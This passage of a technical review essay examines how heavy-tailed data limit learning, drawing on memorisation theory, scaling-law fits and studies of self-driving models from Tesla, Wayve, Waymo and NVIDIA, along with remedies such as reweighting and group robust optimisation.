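With β = 1.25, halving the missing mass takes 32 times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as much. The missing mass can shrink this slowly even while engineers are discovering new kinds quickly, because the new kinds are mostly rarer than the old ones, so each covers less of what remains. The number of kinds seen grows as n^(1/β), so a hundred times as much data reveals about 40 times as many kinds. Linguists call this pattern Heaps' law when they count the different words in a lengthening text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) notes that researchers widely treat Heaps' law as a direct consequence of Zipf's law, though with some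 complications.

### From missing mass to learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) tries to explain why the curves of large neural networks fall so slowly. In theory, the error of a model with a fixed, limited number of parameters should fall as 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, depending on how error is measured. But researchers had measured smaller exponents in large networks.

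Hutter's explanation uses about the simplest learner possible, which stores every labelled example, repeats the label when the same kind of example recurs, and fails on anything new. Its expected error equals the missing mass. On Zipf data, its learning curve therefore has exponent (β−1)/β, which is always below 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0. On geometric data, the error falls as 1/n, and Hutter took the slower curves seen in practice as a hint that real data are not geometric. When Hutter applied the learner to the first 20,469 words of a book, a power law fitted its learning curve reasonably well. The fit got worse for large n because a finite text eventually runs out of new words.

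Hutter admits that this learner is "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. It can't apply what it has learned about one kind of example to another, and that ability is most of what makes neural networks useful.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that how often each is useful follows a Zipf distribution. If each quantum takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the network learns the common ones first and the loss falls with exponent (β−1)/β, as in Hutter's model. The overall loss curve is smooth even if the network learns each quantum suddenly.

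To test this, they built an artificial task from 500 puzzles, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The puzzles appeared in the training data with Zipf frequencies, with β = 1.4. Networks learned them roughly in order of frequency, making no visible progress on each one until its error suddenly dropped. The number of steps needed to learn a puzzle with frequency p grew as p^(−0.81), more slowly than the predicted 1/p, so a puzzle ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 in training steps instead of 0.29.

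The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted a small model's correct predictions into clusters that seemed to rely on the same skill. The cluster sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On most words, the loss improved gradually as models grew, so either most words draw on many skills or the skills are not separate. They also compared exponents from earlier studies, but found them too messy to be conclusive.

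Later work supports parts of the idea. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions and recovers Hutter's exponent as a special case. However, it suggests that networks learn many subtasks gradually in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It made the same error on the artificial puzzles. Networks may therefore learn rare skills sooner than the simple theory predicts.

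*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) offers a more serious correction. It studies artificial data in which small features combine into larger ones, as words combine into phrases. Giving the features Zipf frequencies turns the learning curve into a power law when the model classifies the data. When the model predicts the next word, the curve is a power law even without Zipf frequencies, and adding them doesn't change how fast it eventually falls. A slow learning curve may therefore come from the way features combine, so it doesn't prove that the data have a heavy tail.

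### Why a good learner memorises

In heavy-tailed data, a large share of the kinds of example that appear will do so only once. A learner can memorise such an example or treat it as noise. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner has to memorise to do nearly as well as possible on long-tailed data. This conflicts with the usual textbook warning that a model that memorises every oddity in its training data will do badly on new cases.

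Feldman measures memorisation by training a model with and without a given example. The score is the probability that the model gets the example right when the training data includes it, minus the probability when the data leaves it out. A score near 1 means that the model would not have learned the answer from the rest of the data.

Suppose only one of n training examples is of a certain kind. That kind may have a probability of around 1/n, in which case it will keep appearing, and ignoring it will add about 1/n to the error rate. Or it may be so rare that it will almost never appear again, in which case memorising the example does no good but little harm. One example is not enough to tell which case applies, so the best policy is to memorise every such example.

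By Feldman's theorem, a learner's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least τ times the expected number of one-off training examples (the only ones of their kind) that it gets wrong. Here τ is the average probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n examples. When a distribution has hardly any kinds with probability near 1/n, τ is negligible, and the learner can ignore one-off examples with little added error. In a long-tailed distribution, such kinds have enough total probability that ignoring them raises the error noticeably.

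Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind's frequency proportional to 1/i, and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fails to fit those examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. With ten equally common labels, even the best learner is wrong on about 15% of new cases. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate that about 17% of new cases will be of unseen kinds, because a guess among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time.

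The theorem also implies that limiting memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare groups. Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which protects people's data by limiting how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites private models that scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models with ordinary training. Private models tend to make their mistakes on unusual images.

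Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory more directly. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks for each dataset, each on a random 70% of the images, because leaving out one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs. For any training image, they could compare the networks trained on it with those that were not.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them cut test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images cut it by 2.6. For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, the networks had memorised at least one training image that clearly affected their accuracy on that test image. Of these test images, 1,298 had only one such training image.

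The clearest result came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. The removed images apparently helped with those test images and little else, as the theory predicts for rare kinds of image.

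Some of the effect comes from how people collected the photographs. The strongest pairs of training and test photographs were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same set, which would make a safety test misleading. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar objects in different photographs. On handwritten digits, which vary much less, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs.

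*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first such check on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts language tasks as further support for Feldman. The survey also warns that memorising does harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of rare features. That would be valuable in driving, where a model may meet a new combination of familiar things, such as a worker holding a loose stop sign.

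Feldman's argument implies that one clip of a fallen motorcyclist might be enough to improve a driving model's response to similar scenes, but only if the clip changes the weights and the change lasts through the rest of training. The theorem assumes that a good learner can make and keep such a change.

### How common cases could drown out rare ones

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that common cases often keep moving a model's weights during gradient descent even after the model has learned them, because driving data are ambiguous as well as heavy-tailed. A driver who comes up behind a parked van may reasonably wait or go round it, but the recording shows only what that driver did. Even after a model has learned that both choices are fine, each new recording still moves its weights towards the choice that driver made.

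The effect can be calculated for an artificial dataset in which 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally correct labels. The other 10% are rare examples whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each has a single correct label. The network has one hidden layer (units between input and output), each input consists of d numbers, and training uses one example per step. Learning a rare example of probability p requires moving the weights of one hidden unit far enough in a particular direction.

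If a rare example has probability p of being drawn at each training step, it appears about pT times in T steps. It moves the weights in the same direction each time, so the total movement it causes, called the signal, is proportional to pT.

Examples of the common type appear at nearly every step, and each moves the weights in a random direction. These movements partly cancel, so T of them add up to about √T. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a typical movement lies along the direction that matters for the rare example, so the total noise in that direction is about √(T/d).

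The signal-to-noise ratio is p√(Td). The network can learn the rare example reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). With d = 1,000, an example with a probability of one in 100,000 needs about 10 million steps, during which it appears 100 times. An example ten times rarer needs a billion steps and appears 1,000 times. On this account, a rarer example appears less often and also needs more appearances to be learned.

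After T steps, the network has learned the kinds with probability above roughly 1/√(dT). In a Zipf list, their number grows as T^(1/(2β)), so the share of cases the network has not learned falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). This exponent is half the one for missing mass. Training on 100 times as much data divides the unlearned share by only 3.2 when β = 2 and by only 1.6 when β = 1.25.

### Does the noise argument hold?

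The companion essay calls this derivation a rigorous proof, which is too strong. The derivation shows how large the signal and noise would be if both simply accumulated throughout training, but it doesn't follow a network's training from start to finish. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse, but they report no experiments with networks of any depth.

The bound of 1/(d·p²) exceeds the ordinary wait for a first example, about 1/p, only when p is below 1/d. With a thousand dimensions, the noise affects only cases rarer than one in a thousand, and with a million dimensions, only cases rarer than one in a million. It isn't clear how many dimensions count in a large driving model, so we can't say which rare cases the argument covers.

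A more basic problem is that the noise may not keep growing as √T for the whole of training. The hidden units in this network output zero until their input passes a threshold, and an example that leaves a unit at zero does not change the unit's incoming weights. In the network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct to show that the task is possible, the units for rare examples stay at zero on common ones. As training approaches that solution, common examples would stop adding noise to those units' weights. The noise could still interfere with learning earlier, while the units respond to all examples.

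Hutter's work suggests another reason for doubt. Adding noisy labels to the toy model didn't change the exponent for Zipf data, once the unavoidable error from the noise was subtracted. That learner keeps a separate record for each kind of case, so ambiguity about parked vans can't affect what it learns about fallen motorcyclists. A heavy tail and ambiguous labels are therefore not enough to halve the exponent. Rare and common cases also have to share weights, and the training method has to let one disturb the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are wrong to speak of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", because the data contains the information and the difficulty lies in how gradient descent uses it.

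The training method seems to matter. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that under plain gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The difference was much smaller with Adam, a widely used method that rescales the update to each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. They reproduced the effect with image models and simple linear models, and proved for a simplified case that plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient does not. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam in the experiment where rare puzzles took less time than expected.

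These results don't fully answer the noise argument. Adam boosts weak signals, but if noise from common cases reaches the same weight, Adam boosts that too. The puzzles had no ambiguous answers, so they could not show the effect Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe. An experiment that varied ambiguity and rarity separately in a realistic network would test the argument much better. Until someone runs that experiment, the argument gives a plausible reason why rare cases might need many more examples than a simple count suggests, but its exponent is not reliable for forecasting.

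### The exponent in real language models

As their one piece of outside evidence, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the "Chinchilla law" for language models has an exponent below 0.1, close to what their formula gives for β = 1.25. At an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10^20 times as much data, which would rule out relying on more data alone.

The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their fitted formula for the loss is 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, with both exponents well above 0.1. Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

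The constant 1.69 probably explains much of the difference. It is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose next. Suppose the model is very large and the training text grows from 10 billion to a trillion tokens. By the formula, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls by a factor of 3.6, from 0.65 to 0.18. The total loss falls only from 2.34 to 1.87, and anyone who fitted a power law to those totals without the constant would get an exponent of about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues measured several exponents below 0.1 for a family of language models called Pythia.

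The part above the floor is the better guide to safety. If waiting behind a van and passing it are both safe, a driving model's failure to predict which one a driver will do is not dangerous. The noise argument is also about the part above the floor, because it covers cases that the network could learn but has not.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' results from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted two more sets of training runs and got data exponents between 0.24 and 0.36 with a formula like Hoffmann's. That formula assumes that model size and data act independently, but they found that the two interact. They predicted held-out runs better by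 raising the sum of the formula's two terms to a power between 0.31 and 0.45. With this change, the loss above the floor falls with a data exponent of only about 0.15 to 0.20 when the model is very large.

| Basis for the exponent | Data exponent | Extra data needed to cut the error above the floor a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's figure | 0.1 | 10^20 times |
| Chinchilla runs, original fit | 0.28 | 14 million times |
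| Chinchilla runs, refitted | 0.37 | 300,000 times |
| Later runs, size and data separate | 0.24 to 0.36 | 360,000 to 210 million times |
| Later runs, size and data combined | 0.15 to 0.20 | 10 billion to 20 trillion times |

Compared with any of these fits, Mobileye's figure overstates the data needed by a factor of at least several million. But even the lowest estimate is 300,000 times as much data, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that adding more of the same data is a slow way to make errors very rare.

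The exponents remain uncertain because a low floor with a slow decline can fit the same runs as a high floor with a fast one. Videau and colleagues' formula lowered the estimated floor from 0.45 to 0.03 for one of their two datasets, but they warn against concluding that the true floor is near zero. None of the runs was large enough to show the loss levelling off. The fits also describe average loss on text, which can fall as predictions of common words improve, even while accuracy on rare facts lags behind. Nobody has shown that driving data follow the same curve.

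## The case that more data and larger models will cover the tail

Even with the most favourable exponent fitted to language models, removing the last errors would take a very large amount of extra data of the same kind. Several companies that build self-driving cars still rely mainly on larger models and more varied data to handle the tail. They expect a good enough model to cope with situations absent from its training data. The slogan for this view is the AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods trained at large scale eventually work best. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who only partly agree, call this approach "the implicit playbook across much of the field".

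### How Tesla, Wayve and Waymo put it

Tesla comes closest to the pure form of this view. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a single neural network that turns camera video directly into steering and acceleration. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company gave up separate perception and planning programs partly because nobody could write down the trade-offs a driver makes. For example, if there is a puddle on the car's side of a two-way road, a rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, but a person who could see that the road was empty would go round it.

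Elluswamy also says that the network generalises to extreme scenes. In one clip, a Tesla brakes firmly for a car spinning towards a barrier, before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. Because the clip was hand-picked, it shows that the network can do this but not how often it does.

Wayve, a British company, supplies driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that every drive includes something new, so a car has to reason about things missing from its training data. When Wayve took its British-trained model to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of data to get within 10% of its best performance. Each new country after that needed less. Kendall says that safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged, while road signs and local rules took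 more learning. According to a funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan site, Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without first tuning the model to any of them. These results are good evidence that common skills transfer, but we can learn little from them about failures that happen once in a million miles.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the industry first built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and recognize green lights, but this approach became unmaintainable as systems grew. Waymo now prefers a few large models because they can learn what matters from vast datasets instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

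But Waymo departs from the pure view. Its cars use lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, and separate software checks each planned path. Waymo also rejects Tesla's route to market. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Kendall also favours radar and lidar for the long tail, and says Wayve can't just add data and hope mistakes go away.

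### New combinations of familiar parts

Most rare situations are new arrangements of familiar parts. For example, a worker holding a loose stop sign is an unusual combination of a worker, a pole and a stop sign, all of which are common. Kendall describes a corner case as a couple of edge cases coming together. A model that has learned the parts and how they affect one another may not need to see every combination.

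The road scenes in the earlier example have 20 independent features, each present in one scene in ten. If a learner treated every combination of features as a separate kind of scene, about 15% of new scenes would still contain a combination absent from its training data after 10,000 scenes, and about 1.4% would after a million. But if the right response depends only on the individual features and on how pairs of them interact, there are just 190 pairs to learn, and 10,000 scenes contain about 100 examples of each. A learner that exploited this could handle nearly every scene, including those with combinations that were not in its training data.

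The mathematical accounts of slow learning by Hutter, Michaud and colleagues, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua all assume that a model learns each rare kind of case or skill separately. If common cases teach most of what a rare case requires, a model has far fewer separate things to learn than there are rare kinds, and the missing mass overstates its error.

The saving in data shrinks as more features interact. With 20 features there are 1,140 groups of three, and 10,000 scenes contain only about ten examples of each. There are 4,845 groups of four, with about one example each. The worker's stop sign is hard for this reason. Its unusual meaning depends on both the worker holding it and the pole being loose, and a model that knew the parts separately might stop, treat the sign as an ordinary one and drive on.

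### What the internet and large fleets add

Knowing the familiar parts of a scene doesn't help when another part is new. A fleet may never have filmed an aeroplane on a road, but the internet has plenty of pictures and descriptions of aeroplanes. Developers therefore often start with a model already trained on large amounts of text, images or video, and then train it to drive. Waymo uses models that combine vision and language for scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. According to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026), Waymo has also adapted a general simulator from Google DeepMind to generate scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

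A self-driving car has to respond correctly to an aeroplane as well as recognise it, and pretraining seems more likely to provide the recognition than the driving skill.

For the remaining cases, the companies rely on data from their fleets. In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Whether 10 billion miles is enough depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix resolves. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, the fixes made over that distance would remove only about 10% of them if each fix resolved one kind, but nearly all of them if each resolved 100.

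Tesla's fleet passed the mark in May 2026. The car news site Carscoops put the total at 10.03 billion miles, growing by about 29 million a day, and noted that owners still had no version they could use unsupervised. But TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of Tesla's system, says that Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began operating in Austin in September 2026.

Owners still lacked an unsupervised version at 10 billion miles. This is only weak evidence against the general view that more data and larger models will cover the tail, because total mileage is a crude measure of what a model has learned. Tesla discards most of what its cars record. Elluswamy describes reducing "500 years of driving" to an essential set, using triggers that select unusual scenes and moments when the model's prediction differed from what happened.

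### Scaling laws measured on driving

The most thorough driving study is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous 5. The models received positions, road lines and traffic-light states, not raw camera images, so the study tested prediction and planning but not perception.

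The driving models' loss fell smoothly with training compute C, following a power law plus a constant. The optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the optimal number of training examples as C^0.44, so ten times as much compute calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same compute, the best driving models were around 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because driving models need more data to capture the less common ways of driving. If so, the amount of data may limit performance more than model size does.

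Baniodeh and colleagues then tested whether lower loss meant better driving. After a little extra training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second simulated scenarios, selected to be interesting and varied. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more computing failed less often. This is encouraging, but the measure combines crashes with overly timid driving, and doesn't show how fast serious crashes became rarer. The researchers also caution that their range of computing, a little over a factor of a hundred, is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

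Another of their results supports the argument from large fleets. They trained some models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching others helped as much as two or three miles of demonstrated driving, so a fleet can collect useful training data from every vehicle it passes. All the data came from Waymo's own sensors, though, and footage from other sources might be less useful.

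Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a small network to predict a car's path over three seconds from a front camera image, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The part of the error above an estimated floor fell with an exponent of about 0.4, steeper than any of the fits to language models. But by 8,192 hours, the floor made up about 93% of the remaining error. They estimated that reducing the average error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, while 5% would take 273,000.

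That average is a poor measure of performance on the tail. Because 92% of the data was ordinary lane keeping, the average could hardly change even if the model got much better at rare scenes.

In simulation, the same networks stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and went only about a kilometre before leaving the road. Naumann and colleagues partly blame a distribution shift that the car itself causes. A small steering error puts the car in a position human drivers rarely occupy, where it has few examples to follow, so it makes a larger error. Waymo's models may have avoided this because they were better at planning, or because the simulations differed. Elluswamy acknowledges that a model can look excellent on recorded data and still drive badly.

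Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked inside driving networks to see what they had learned as scale increased. They trained one set of models to imitate human drivers and another by reinforcement learning, in which a model drives in simulation and is rewarded for good results. The imitation models improved with more data but levelled off at about 20,000 nine-second scenes. The reinforcement learning models had far fewer collisions, though they were trained on no more than 10,000 scenes.

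Jeon and colleagues then tested whether they could read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the networks' internal activity. Larger datasets helped the networks ignore distant vehicles that didn't matter, but in near-collisions the networks still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the network usually made its plan safer. This partly supports the argument from familiar parts, because the networks could use a correct prediction once they had one. But removing random vehicles from a scene, which ought to make driving easier, made the networks drive worse, apparently because they had also learned some accidental patterns.

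### Driving models that reason in words

Some newer models write a short explanation of the scene before choosing a path. An unusual scene may not closely resemble any recorded path, but a description such as "barriers block the lane and there is room on the right" fits many familiar ones. Reasoning in words is meant to help the model combine familiar parts in a new situation. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can reason this way when a scene requires it, since doing so all the time would make the car too slow to react.

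NVIDIA measured the effect in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The company took a model pretrained on images and text, including material about driving, and trained it further on 700,000 video clips, each paired with an explanation linking something visible in the scene to a driving decision. The model writes an explanation, then uses it to plan six seconds of movement, all within about a tenth of a second.

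On difficult scenes, the closest of the reasoning model's six proposed paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a similar model that didn't reason. A model that only named the manoeuvre, without giving reasons, achieved about half of this gain.

NVIDIA then ran both models through 75 difficult simulated scenes. Reasoning cut the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. The gap between the models was about the same when counting only close encounters that were the car's fault. So reasoning probably helps the car stay on the road, but 75 scenes are too few to show whether it prevents collisions.

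A good explanation also doesn't guarantee good driving. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasoning, its explanations improved but matched its actions less often, and its path got slightly worse. Also rewarding it for acting as it had written fixed both problems. A sensible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model had interpreted an unfamiliar scene correctly.

### The cost of the last factors of ten

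The main objection to relying on scale is the amount of data and the number of parameters it would require. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider cutting a model's loss from one in a hundred to one in a million, the kind of improvement they think safe driving needs. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, that means multiplying both the data and the parameters by 10^40. Supporters of scaling reply that the exponent isn't fixed, and a larger one would greatly reduce both requirements.

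| Exponent | Example | Data to cut error tenfold | Data to cut error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's figure | 10^10 times | 10^40 times |
| 0.2 | Language models, a low fit above the floor | 100,000 times | 10^20 times |
| 0.4 | Naumann and colleagues' driving model, above the floor | about 320 times | 10^10 times |
| 1 | Classical learning theory | 10 times | 10,000 times |

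Yet even an exponent of 0.4 isn't enough. Naumann and colleagues' largest dataset covered about 250,000 miles, and 10^10 times that distance is roughly 750 years of all US traffic.

Larger models can reach the same performance with less data. When Naumann and colleagues increased their network from 18 million to 31 million parameters, it matched the smaller one's best result with 63% less data. For lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, it needed 78% less. The mix of data matters too. Baniodeh and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which adding more long-tail scenes brought significant gains. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that the scaling law itself changes when a model also learns to predict how the world will develop, because recordings of a driver's actions alone give the model relatively little to learn from.

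Savings of this size are not enough to support the reply, however. If a larger model always needed 63% less data, the 750 years would become about 280. To make the last tenfold reductions in failures feasible, improvements have to make failures decline faster with scale, or developers have to keep finding new improvements. Wayve's experience of needing less data in each new country is the right sort of evidence, but it concerns ordinary driving competence. None of these studies measured how quickly dangerous failures in real traffic decline with scale, so nobody can yet reliably estimate the exponent of that decline.

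Kendall told Sequoia Capital that with unlimited data, Wayve's current approach would produce a car that could drive anywhere, but that it would amount to a lookup table and be neither affordable nor technically feasible. Wayve therefore searches its data for unusual events and for scenes its model handles badly, and trains on those. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that pretraining, simulation and mining a fleet's recordings for rare events speed up learning, but they doubt that these methods will be enough unless engineers also aim them at specific, repeatable failures.

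## The case for seeking out and manufacturing rare cases

Collecting more ordinary driving data mostly adds scenes that a model can already handle. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) reviewed a random sample of Waymo's recordings and judged that the company's car was the only moving road user in about half of the sample. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car. Many engineers accept that larger models and datasets help, but argue that developers also have to shift effort to rare cases. Developers can give rare examples more weight in training, search recordings for more of them, or create them in a simulator.

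### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gave a mathematical argument for doing this. At each training step, the program averages the gradients of n examples, where an example's gradient is the change to the weights that would most improve the result on it. Suppose dangerous events make up a share ρ of the examples, and the gradients of ordinary examples average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add nothing but noise. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with a filtered one, which sets the gradient of every ordinary example to zero. Both have the same expected value, but under a further assumption about the size of the gradients,

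Var(usual average) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(filtered average).

If ρ is one in a million, the usual average has at least a million times the variance.

Suppose every dangerous example has the same gradient, and ordinary gradients are just as large but cancel out. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true gradient then takes about 100 trillion examples with the usual average. With the filtered average, it takes about 100 million, of which about 100 are dangerous. The number of examples required grows as 1/ρ² with the usual average and as 1/ρ with the filtered one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's noise argument about common cases has the same squared dependence on rarity as the usual average.

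Filtering removes the noise but doesn't make dangerous events easier to find, since someone still has to search 100 million examples for those 100. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Liu and Feng warn that the variance could increase "exponentially with the rarity" of dangerous events. They define rarity as −log₁₀ρ, where ρ is the probability of the event, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. Exponential growth in rarity therefore means only that the variance is inversely proportional to the probability.

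The theorem's two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together when the task is learning to drive. It assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, which is plausible only once the model has mastered ordinary driving. It also assumes that gradients are about as large on ordinary examples as on dangerous ones, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. They say neither assumption has to hold exactly. The theorem is a better fit for training virtual cars to create danger around a car under test, because those cars learn almost nothing about this from uneventful traffic. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, virtual cars trained in this way made testing thousands of times faster.

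Liu and Feng also argue that it doesn't matter whether dangerous events have a long-tailed distribution, only that they are rare in a complicated environment. The theorem does depend only on their total probability ρ, but the distribution matters for the remedy. Koopman's two cars each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, so the theorem applies equally to both. But collecting examples is manageable for the car that faces 100 kinds of surprise, and not for the one that faces 100,000.

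Even deciding which examples count as dangerous is difficult. A model has to learn from near misses in which the driver did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Much of the recording before a crash may be uneventful and should not count. A road scene also has many variables, such as the weather, the layout and the movements of every road user, so dangerous combinations are hard to describe in advance.

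### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest remedy is to show the model rare examples more often or give their loss a larger weight. If a kind of case has probability p and weight w, its average loss is multiplied by w·p in the training objective, so a large enough w can make up for a small p.

But weighting adds no new information. To make a one-in-a-million kind of case fill a quarter of the training steps, engineers would have to repeat it 250,000 times as often as it occurs, and if they have only one clip, the model sees that clip over and over. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, note that repeating rare examples can cause overfitting, that throwing away common ones loses information, and that reweighting often produces many false alarms. According to Liu and Feng, the usual methods work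 when common cases outnumber rare ones by up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

Bai and colleagues therefore reduce the imbalance in stages. One model discards the obviously safe moments, another classifies the rest, and a final round of training uses only sequences that ended in failure. This worked better than older methods when the imbalance exceeded 10,000 to one, but they tested it in two simple simulations, a lunar lander and a walking robot, not on roads.

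Engineers who can sort their examples into groups have a stronger option. Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of E[loss of model θ on group g].

In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

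At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three tasks. When classifying celebrities' hair colour, it got 41.1% right on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. The network was large enough to memorise every training picture, so its training loss was close to zero on all groups and group DRO had little left to reduce. Group DRO worked when Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on large weights, it scored 86.7% on the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty scored 37.8%.

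The next table compares the methods after Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation for each. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst group's accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

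Reweighting accounts for most of the improvement on the two image tasks, but it slightly lowers performance on the worst group in the sentence task, where it seems to have overemphasised the rare group.

The need for regularisation is consistent with Feldman's case for memorising one-off examples, because the two results concern different kinds of rare example. A network can learn a general rule from the waterbirds on land, which is to look at the bird instead of the background, but it does not have to learn that rule if it memorises all 56 pictures.

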